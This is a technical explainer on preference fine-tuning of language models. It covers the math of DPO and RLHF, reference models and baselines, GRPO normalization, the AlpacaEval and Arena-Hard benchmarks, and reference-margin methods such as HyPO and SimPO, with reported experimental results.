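# Choosing the reference model and the comparison samples in preference fine-tuning of generative models

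## Preference training and the distributions it compares against

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training generative models, which write text or produce images. A developer starts with a model whose output is already fluent, collects judgements that one output is better than another, and adjusts the model to make the better kind more likely. The judgements come from people or from another model.

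A preference judgement ranks one answer above another without showing whether either is good, so what the model learns from an answer depends on what it was compared with. Most methods also compare the model with an earlier copy of itself, to keep it from drifting too far. Researchers use "reference" and "baseline" for both of these comparisons and for three others, and much confusion in the literature comes from treating all five as the same thing.

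### Models, pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y for a prompt x. It generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, and in preference training "the policy" means the model being trained.

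Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good example answers and raise the probability of each one. They then collect preference data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) reviews the standard recipe before proposing a different one. In the standard recipe, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and a human labeller picks one. The answer picked is the chosen sample, y_w (w for winner), and the other is the rejected sample, y_l (l for loser).

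Turning picks into scores takes an assumption, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a single score, or reward, r(x, y), and the difference of two scores fixes the chance that one answer beats the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%.

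As an example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, which the model produces with probabilities π_ref = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) after supervised fine-tuning. Their true scores are ln 4, ln 2 and 0, so the best answer is the rarest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/5. The last probability follows from the other two because the odds multiply (2 × 2 = 4). *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that requiring odds to multiply is stronger than requiring a consistent ranking, and real preferences need not meet this requirement.

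The model now writes two answers independently, and a labeller chooses between them, by coin flip if they are identical. The chosen samples follow the distribution π_w = (0.28, 0.33, 0.39) and the rejected samples follow π_l = (0.12, 0.27, 0.61). Neither distribution equals π_ref, although all the samples come from the same model. C, the worst answer, is still the most common chosen sample because the model writes it so often, so supervised fine-tuning on the chosen samples alone would leave C as the most likely answer.

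### The KL-penalised objective and its solution

The older way of using such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. Then they train the policy to earn high reward while paying a price for leaving the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

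Both averages are over answers sampled from the policy π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse to a single high-reward answer.

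This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Define Z(x) as the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers y, and let

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, so π* is a proper distribution. With π* substituted in, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. The optimum is therefore π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

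Suppose the reference model assigns three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and their multipliers, exp(reward/β), are 4, 2 and 1 at β = 1. The products are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to Z = 1.9, so the optimal probabilities are roughly (0.42, 0.32, 0.26). Halving β squares the multipliers and gives (0.65, 0.24, 0.10). At β = 0.1, the highest-reward answer has 99.9% of the probability. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero for every β, however high its reward.

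### From the solution to the DPO loss

RLHF needs a separate reward model and constant sampling from the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum with one loss on the preference pairs, and it gets there by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term looks fatal, since computing Z(x) means summing over every text the model could write. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the same β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it:

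P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(β log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

What remains is ordinary maximum likelihood. Put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and choose the parameters θ that make the recorded judgements most probable:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])]

In the example, at β = 1, the ratio π*/π_ref is 4/1.9 for A and 1/1.9 for C. The 1.9 cancels when we subtract the logarithms of these ratios, leaving ln 4, and σ(ln 4) is 0.8, the true probability that A beats C.

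A model's margin on a pair is the log-probability it gives the chosen sample minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. The expression inside σ can be rewritten as β times the difference between the policy's margin and the reference model's margin. For the pair (A, C), the reference margin is ln(0.2/0.5), about −0.92, and the policy's margin at the optimum is about +0.47. When training starts from the reference model, the two margins are equal and every pair has the same loss, ln 2. After that, the difference between the margins determines how much weight each pair gets in the gradient.

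In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, provided that the Bradley-Terry model holds, the policy is flexible enough to represent π*, and the preference pairs cover the answers that matter. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that the reference model generated the pairs. When they reuse a public dataset whose source model is unavailable, they first train a substitute reference model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the source model.

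### Five meanings of "reference" and "baseline"

| Term | Where it enters | What replacing it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The KL penalty, the DPO loss | The optimum, and the course of training |
| Rejected distribution | The training pairs | The course of training; also the optimum, if the pairs leave gaps |
| Opponent | The reward, when the reward is a win | In general the optimum; under Bradley-Terry with no KL penalty, only the course of training |
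| Average reward | The policy-gradient estimate | The course of training |
| Benchmark baseline | The evaluation | The reported score |

The formula for π* includes the reference model, so changing the reference model changes the optimum even when the rewards stay the same. If a uniform reference model replaces (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the optimal probabilities of the three answers are (0.57, 0.29, 0.14) for β = 1.

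The rejected distribution does not appear in that formula. With unlimited pairs that include every answer, DPO would reach the same π* whichever model had supplied the rejected samples. Real datasets don't cover every answer, though. If the labellers only compared A with C, then at β = 1 the loss is lowest whenever A is 1.6 times as probable as C, whatever the probability of B. The distributions (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) and (0.62, 0, 0.38) both meet this condition.

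When win rate itself is the training objective, the policy is rewarded for beating an opponent. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a single policy maximises the win rate against every opponent. In this example, that policy always answers A. If the reward is the plain probability of winning and there is a KL penalty, the best policy depends somewhat on the opponent. At β = 0.1, it answers A about 69% of the time when the opponent is π_ref and 71% when the opponent always answers A. When preferences are cyclic, the best policy can change completely with the opponent.

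The benchmark baseline has no part in the training equations. The optimum (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) wins 68% of comparisons against a baseline that always answers C and 37% against one that always answers A, and it is the same model both times. (A developer who picks training settings by their benchmark score does let the baseline back in, through the developer's own choices.)

### Average rewards and GRPO

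The remaining baseline comes from policy-gradient methods, the reinforcement-learning algorithms that RLHF normally uses. The policy generates an answer y to a prompt x and receives a reward R. The update then moves the parameters along R · ∇log π(y|x), which raises the log-probability of y in proportion to R. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, the update strongly pushes up the log-probability of every sampled answer, and the difference between good and bad answers emerges only after many samples. Subtracting a typical reward b from R first makes the update push up the log-probability of better answers and push down that of worse ones.

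The subtraction leaves the expected update alone. Its contribution to the average is

−b · Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = −b · Σ ∇π(y|x) = −b · ∇(1) = 0,

because π · ∇log π equals ∇π and the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. The proof needs b to be independent of the particular answer y. *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of simple policy-gradient methods for preference training, therefore uses a leave-one-out average: *Back to Basics* (2024) scores each of several answers to a prompt against the mean reward of the others.

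Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the answer's own reward. This breaks the independence condition, but it only scales every advantage by (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers, which a larger learning rate offsets. With four answers and rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the leave-one-out method gives the first answer an advantage of 1 and the others −1/3, while the group mean gives 3/4 and −1/4. Training systems often sample from a slightly different version of the policy, correct for this with probability ratios, and clip the ratios to keep them from growing too large. Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that when clipping is applied token by token, subtracting the group mean generally leaves a bias.

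GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that for a single prompt and a large group this only rescales the update, but across prompts it changes their relative weights. When a checker marks answers right or wrong and the policy succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies the update by 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time, and by about 4.6 for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, in the large-group limit, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that the division raises very easy and very hard prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

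*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) named this effect "difficulty bias", but whether it is a fault is less settled than the name suggests. The paper removed both the division and a length normalisation, so its experiments do not isolate the effect of removing the division. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them. *GDPO* (2026) removed only the division while training a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Average accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.3%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76% to zero.

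Reasoning training also shows that the average reward is separate from the reference model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many reasoning systems now train without the KL penalty. A rule that checks the final answer stays accurate however far the policy moves from its starting point, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty. Without the penalty, the objective contains no π_ref, but these systems still subtract an average reward at every step.

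### AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

Much of the published evidence on preference training comes as win rates on two benchmarks, each with its own fixed baseline.

AlpacaEval 2 gives the tested model 805 instructions and compares its answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) notes in a footnote. The score is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing only the prompt can shift this score substantially. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score against its own ordinary answers to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the score to 22.9%.

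The remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then sets the length difference to zero. With this correction, the same prompting trick moves the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Papers usually report both the raw and length-controlled scores, which can differ by more than ten points for the same model.

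Arena-Hard-Auto (usually called Arena-Hard) is the harder test. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts down to 500 demanding ones, many of them technical. The baseline is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. A judge model compares each answer with the baseline's twice, swapping the order the second time. It uses a five-point scale, and a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the 1,000 judgements then gives the win rate.

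Both baselines are now old. The official AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard has not been updated since December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's glossary page. Arena-Hard has a second version, which a GitHub pull request (2026) lists with 750 questions and OpenAI's o3-mini as the baseline. Win rates from the two Arena-Hard versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

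## How the reference model sets the learning signal for each pair

The DPO loss on a pair depends on the reference model only through its margin. With Δ_ref for that margin and Δ_θ for the policy's, the loss is

ℓ = −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)),

and Δ_ref stays constant throughout training as long as the reference model is frozen.

### The gradient weight

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). Here z = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref), and only Δ_θ depends on the trainable parameters, so the chain rule gives

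∇ℓ = −β · σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) · ∇Δ_θ.

Gradient descent moves the parameters along ∇Δ_θ, the direction that makes the chosen sample more probable relative to the rejected one. The reference model affects only the size of this step, not its direction, through the factor σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), a number between 0 and 1 called the pair's gradient weight.

The two margins are equal at the start of training, so every pair begins with a weight of exactly 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out. A pair that the reference model ranks badly wrong therefore starts with no more weight than one it ranks correctly. The weight then falls as Δ_θ rises above Δ_ref and grows towards 1 if Δ_θ drops below it, so the reference margin acts as a separate threshold for each pair. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that when β is very large, the loss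 divided by β approaches max(0, Δ_ref − Δ_θ), which is zero once the policy's margin reaches the reference margin. At ordinary values of β, the cut-off is gradual.

The policy can pass the threshold while still ranking the pair wrongly. If β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −1, the reference model makes the rejected sample about 20 times as probable as the chosen one, and training has reduced that ratio to about 2.7. The policy is now two units past the threshold, so the weight is σ(−2) = 0.119. If the loss ignored the reference model, the weight would be σ(1) = 0.731, about six times as large.

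This example comes from Yuan, Yu and colleagues' *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (2026). They call a pair *pessimistic* when Δ_ref is negative, meaning that the reference model gives the rejected sample the higher probability. When such a pair loses weight while the policy still ranks it wrongly, they call this *premature satisfaction*.

### Whether the low weight is a mistake

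The KL-penalised objective does not always require the policy to go on to rank the pair correctly, although "premature" implies that it should. Taking the ratio of the two answers' probabilities in the formula for π* shows that the optimal margin is Δ_ref + Δr/β, where Δr is the chosen sample's reward minus the rejected sample's. If 80% of labellers would pick the chosen sample in the example above, then Δr = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the optimal margin is −1.61, which the policy's margin of −1 already exceeds.

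If the dataset contained this pair many times, with labels split 80 to 20, DPO would push the policy back. The majority labels would contribute 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095 upwards and the minority labels 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.176 downwards. The optimal policy ranks the pair correctly only if more than 95% of labellers agree on the winner. The low weight therefore follows from the KL penalty, and it is a fault only if the penalty is unwanted for that pair.

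Most preference datasets, however, hold only one label per pair, so there are no minority labels to limit the margin. With any reference model, the loss on the pair keeps falling however large the margin becomes. Δ_ref then controls how quickly the policy increases the margin, which matters a good deal when training lasts only one to three passes through the data.

Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the optimal margin is positive on every pair. Their proof does not establish this. They start from the KL-penalised optimum π*, raise the margin on a pair that breaks the condition, and show that the DPO loss falls. But when a pair has a single recorded winner, raising its margin lowers the loss whether or not the condition holds. When labels occur in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, π* minimises the DPO loss whether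 the margins are positive or negative.

### How common pessimistic pairs are

Yuan and colleagues counted pessimistic pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 training pairs in which GPT-4 judged answers from several language models. They computed Δ_ref under three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, a supervised fine-tuned model, and a model trained further with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. The stronger versions gave fewer pessimistic pairs, but about 45% of the pairs were still pessimistic under the SimPO-trained model.

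Answer length accounts for some of this. Each added token can only lower an answer's probability, so longer answers tend to score lower even if every token is natural. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that chosen answers are usually longer. They tested four preference-trained models on one dataset, and the models gave the chosen answer the higher probability in 40–42% of pairs. This rose to 53–54% when they divided each log-probability by the answer's length. A negative Δ_ref is therefore weak evidence that the reference model's ranking of quality differs from the labeller's.

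Yang and colleagues report a similar figure, 45.5%, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a related dataset at β = 0.1. They counted pairs for which even the optimal margin, Δ_ref + Δr/β, is negative. This is nearly the same as counting pairs with a negative reference margin, because Δr/β averages 0.20 while the reference margins have a standard deviation of 46.7. The average reward gap, Δr, is therefore 0.02. A gap that small would mean labellers picked the winner 50.5% of the time, which suggests that the rewards are on too small a scale to serve as Bradley-Terry scores.

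The worked example's β of 1 is 10 to 100 times the usual setting, but real margins are also much larger than 3, as the spread of 46.7 shows. For a pair with Δ_ref = −46.7 and β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.009 by the time the policy gives both answers equal probability. The pair has then almost stopped contributing, so premature satisfaction is severe. At β = 0.01 the weight is still 0.385 at that point, and the problem is fairly mild.

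### Ranking by implicit reward and ranking by probability

The same threshold explains why DPO's *implicit reward*, β log(π_θ/π_ref), can rank a pessimistic pair correctly when the policy itself does not. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly whenever Δ_θ > Δ_ref, but the policy does so only when Δ_θ > 0.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that the policy's own ranking accuracy was below 60% on most common datasets for well-known preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. Most of the fall in the loss came from pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

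They prove that the ranking of a pessimistic pair flips when its loss has dropped from the initial 0.693 to −log σ(−βΔ_ref), which is 0.049 for β = 1 and Δ_ref = −3. A developer who stops training when the validation loss is lowest will usually stop long before most pessimistic pairs flip.

In their study of reference policies, Liu and colleagues report both accuracies for a range of β. They trained Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B on UltraFeedback and tested them on its validation pairs.

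| β | Mistral: implicit reward | Mistral: policy | Tulu 2: implicit reward | Tulu 2: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

As the weight formula predicts, shrinking β raises the policy's accuracy by more than 20 points but hardly changes the accuracy of the implicit reward. To create an implicit reward gap of 1, the policy's margin must move 10 units from the reference margin at β = 0.1 and 200 units at β = 0.005. The larger move is enough to overturn most pessimistic margins.

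A model can rank pairs accurately and still write badly. Tulu 2 ranked most accurately at β = 0.005, but its generated text degenerated at that setting. Chen and colleagues likewise found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but that the win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They suggest that pushing the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining, and they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. A remedy for premature satisfaction therefore has to improve the model's outputs as well as its rankings.

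### HyPO: treating a pessimistic reference as neutral

As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, a one-line change that replaces Δ_ref in the loss with max(0, Δ_ref). Pairs with a positive or zero reference margin keep their DPO weight. On pessimistic pairs, the threshold moves up to zero and the weight becomes σ(−βΔ_θ), which in the worked example is 0.731 instead of 0.119. The change adds almost no computation. One training run took 7.1 hours with one method and 7.2 with the other.

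(The name is unfortunate. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) had already used HyPO for an unrelated method, Hybrid Preference Optimization, which combines the DPO loss on a fixed dataset with a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples.)

HyPO's clip also moves the optimum. In the earlier three-answer example with β = 1, DPO's loss on the comparison of A with C is lowest when A is 1.6 times as probable as C. This ratio would be 4 with no reference model, and it is about 3.5 for HyPO. HyPO's ratio stays below 4 because the clip does not affect the 20% of labels that favour C, for which the reference margin is positive. HyPO therefore removes most of the KL penalty's effect on pairs like this one.

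Yang and colleagues took another route to a loss that is algebraically identical to a smoothed version of HyPO. They start from the KL-penalised objective, require the policy's margin to be at least some positive value on every pair, and replace the unknown reward gap with zero. This derivation gives a rationale for the clip as a conservative way to enforce correct rankings, but it assumes that the labels are correct.

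For their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues trained four models on versions of UltraFeedback. In addition to the clip, these runs used a SimPO-trained reference model of the same architecture. The loss subtracted a further constant of 10, which they call a "home advantage", from the policy's margin. This raises the weight on every pair.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | HyPO with both additions | Arena-Hard: DPO | HyPO with both additions |
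|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6% | 32.8% | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1% | 38.9% | 15.4% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3% | 34.7% | 23.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.9% | 49.5% | 31.5% | 35.2% |

The reported average relative improvement over DPO is 41.2%. That figure includes the raw AlpacaEval scores and is high largely because some baseline scores were low, as in the rise from 7.9% to 13.9%. The average gain in length-controlled win rate is about 8 points.

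In the ablation, DPO averages 32.1% over the two Llama-3 models and both AlpacaEval scores, the clip alone 36.8%, and the full method 41.0%. The clip therefore accounts for 4.7 of the 8.9 points gained, and the better reference model and the added constant together account for the other 4.2. The reference model matters more than the constant, since removing it from the full method lowers the average by 4.1 points and removing the constant lowers it by 1.5. The ablation has no run of ordinary DPO with the SimPO-trained reference model, so it doesn't show how much the clip would add once the reference model is already better.

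The cleanest evidence comes from a separate comparison of two runs that differed only in the clip. Both started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, used it as the reference model, and set β to 0.01. The clip raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 28.8% and the policy's ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%. In direct comparisons, the HyPO model's answers beat the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. This moderate advantage appeared at a β where premature satisfaction should be mild. At β = 0.1 the clip changes the weights far more, which could make it more useful or more disruptive.

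The full HyPO method did worse than DPO on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 70.3%, against 73.5% for DPO and 74.8% before preference training. Starting from the Llama-3 base model, it scored 49.7%, against 54.7% for DPO. Yuan and colleagues write that HyPO maintains or improves performance on all the tasks they tested, which is not true of GSM8K. However, HyPO's average over six tasks was the highest in three of the four settings.

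There is little outside evidence on whether the clip helps. Yang and colleagues ran a clipped reference margin as a baseline for their own method, which adds a larger margin to pairs whose answers have low probability under the reference model. The clip reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9% and their method 34.0%, as judged by GPT-4.1. The comparison did not include ordinary DPO, so it does not show whether clipping helps. Scores from other papers cannot replace the missing baseline, because DPO scores differ between papers by much more than any gain from the clip. Ordinary DPO from Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 25.1% in Yang and colleagues' main results and 40.9% in those of Yuan and colleagues.

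### When the reference model is right and the label is wrong

HyPO relies on the label whenever the label and the reference model conflict. Yuan and colleagues concede that HyPO may amplify the error if the label is wrong and the reference model is right. Suppose the reference model makes the better answer 20 times as probable as the worse one, but the labeller swaps them by mistake. The recorded pair then has Δ_ref = −3. At β = 1, DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 on this pair, and the weight falls to 0.119 by the time the policy's margin reaches −1. HyPO starts at 0.953 and is still at 0.731. DPO's drop in weight, which counts as premature satisfaction on a correctly labelled pair, here limits how much the policy learns from the labeller's mistake.

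A stronger learning signal may not help even when a pair is labelled correctly. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on one half of a dataset and ranked the pairs in the other half by their DPO loss, treating those with the highest loss as difficult. For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback gave better results than training on all of it. To check whether the difficult pairs were simply mislabelled, they flipped the labels of the most difficult 40%, and performance still declined. They conclude that such pairs exceed the model's capacity. However, they ran this test on a small, carefully curated dataset, and they acknowledge that UltraFeedback, where difficult pairs did more damage, contains known labelling errors, so mislabelling may still explain the damage there.

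*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the DPO loss by a factor that shrinks when the implicit reward ranks a pair wrongly. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 54.7%. Putting extra emphasis on the misranked pairs instead gave worse results than ordinary DPO.

"Misranked" here means Δ_θ < Δ_ref, which is a different condition from Δ_ref < 0, so this finding is not simply the opposite of HyPO's. In the worked example, the policy's margin of −1 is above the reference margin of −3, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly and FocalPO gives it a weight of 0.118, almost the same as DPO's. The two methods change DPO's weight in opposite directions when the reference margin is negative and the policy's margin is even lower. With Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −5, DPO's weight is 0.88, HyPO raises it to 0.99 and FocalPO lowers it to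 0.71. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues with the Llama-3 base model, the clip alone scored 28.8% and FocalPO 27.2%, both above DPO's 24.3%.

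## Fixed, stronger, moving and absent reference models compared

HyPO overrides the reference model on some pairs and keeps it on the others. A developer can also drop the reference model, replace it with a stronger one or update it during training.

### The case for dropping the reference model

The case rests on three claims: the reference model caps improvement, it is absent when the finished model writes, and it costs memory.

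The reference model is usually the model the developer wants to improve, so the KL term penalizes every change to it, good or bad. Liu and colleagues describe this as a possible ceiling on performance. But the penalty discourages change without setting a fixed limit on it, and with a small enough β, the policy puts almost all its probability on the best answer the reference model can write. Whether β can be made that small without breaking the model has to be tested by experiment.

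The second claim, from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), is that DPO trains the ratio π_θ/π_ref, but users sample from π_θ alone. *SimPO* reports that after DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because π_ref is a factor in π*, so the trained policy already includes its contribution and doesn't need it again at inference. Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to text quality, as Chen and colleagues found.

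Keeping a reference model with 7 billion parameters in memory alongside the policy takes about 14 GB more at two bytes per parameter. A frozen reference model always assigns the same log-probabilities to a fixed dataset, so a developer can compute them in advance, two per pair, and then unload the model. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) did this with seven reference models in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*. Precomputing doesn't work if the reference model keeps changing or if the policy writes new answers during training.

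### How far β can fall

The runs in which Liu and colleagues measured ranking accuracy also test the first claim. They trained the fine-tuned models mistral-7b (from Mistral 7B) and tulu-2-7b (from Llama 2 7B) for three passes through the data, using each as its own reference model, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

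| β | mistral-7b | tulu-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | degenerate text |

Zephyr and Tulu 2, the projects these models come from, used 0.1 in their own DPO runs. That setting holds the policy back, but the best value is close to the one at which the model collapses. The smaller Qwen2 1.5B also peaked at 0.02, though its scores ranged only from 4.75% to 5.89% before it degenerated at 0.001.

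The collapse seems to start with a few tokens. As β shrinks, the policy enormously changes the probabilities of a small set of tokens, while the KL penalty applies only to the answer as a whole. An average log-probability change of −10 makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Among common tokens, the end-of-answer token lost the most probability, and answers grew longer.

### Removing only the reference model

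Liu and colleagues also removed π_ref from the DPO loss and changed nothing else. The implicit reward is then β log π_θ(y|x). They prove that this loss corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely its probability is spread. The policy's KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus its entropy, so removing π_ref is equivalent to using a uniform reference model, which assigns gibberish the same probability as fluent text.

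A third version replaced the reference model's probability with the fine-tuned model's own probability for the answer without the prompt. This probability is still higher for fluent text, but not for text that fits the question. β was tuned separately for each loss on mistral-7b.

| Reference model | Best β | Win rate | Policy's ranking accuracy | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model with the prompt (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 359 |
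| Fine-tuned model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63% | 60.2% | 389 |
| None | 100 | 12.84% | 69.7% | 745 |

The policy trained without a reference model ranked pairs most accurately but had the lowest win rate, and its answers were twice as long as DPO's. This result counts against the claim that training and inference must rank answers the same way.

Its best β, 100, is also odd. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra entropy prevents degeneration. Another likely reason is that, at this β, the loss is almost flat once the policy ranks a pair correctly, so that pair has little further effect on training. In either case, without a reference model, the loss needed another way to limit training.

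### Stronger reference models

Next, Liu and colleagues kept the DPO loss and replaced the reference model with a better one. They tried Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (mistral-v0.2), which itself scores 20.55%, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (llama3), which scores 34.40%. The table gives the best result over all values of β.

| Reference model | Policy trained from mistral-7b | Policy trained from tulu-2-7b |
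|---|---|---|
| The policy's own starting model | 16.25% | 10.46% |
| mistral-v0.2 | 20.25% | 7.85% |
| llama3 | 15.37% | 11.17% |

The reference model that worked best for mistral-7b harmed tulu-2-7b, which wrote degenerate text with it at every β of 0.1 or below. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model must be compatible with the policy. They note that mistral-7b and mistral-v0.2 share a base model, while Tulu 2 and Llama 3 both descend from the Llama family.

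This explanation rests on four pairings and has no independent measure of compatibility. KL divergence is the obvious candidate, but estimates of it over long texts are very noisy, and Tulu 2 and Llama 3 divide text into different tokens. Some of the differences are also small. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points on the same benchmark, so neither llama3 result is clearly different from using the policy itself as the reference. The firm findings are that mistral-v0.2 gained 4 points with one policy and failed with the other.

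Even the 4-point gain may be mostly imitation. The policy scored slightly below its reference model (20.25% against 20.55%), and it reached 18.74% at β = 10, where the optimal policy is close to the reference model. A developer who has mistral-v0.2 could use it directly. The method would be more valuable with a reference model too large to deploy, but llama3, the only such model in the study, helped little or not at all.

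### SimPO: an average per token and a fixed target

SimPO drops the reference model and makes two other changes. Its loss on a pair is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a positive constant. DPO has a separate threshold for each pair, Δ_ref, but SimPO has the same target for all of them.

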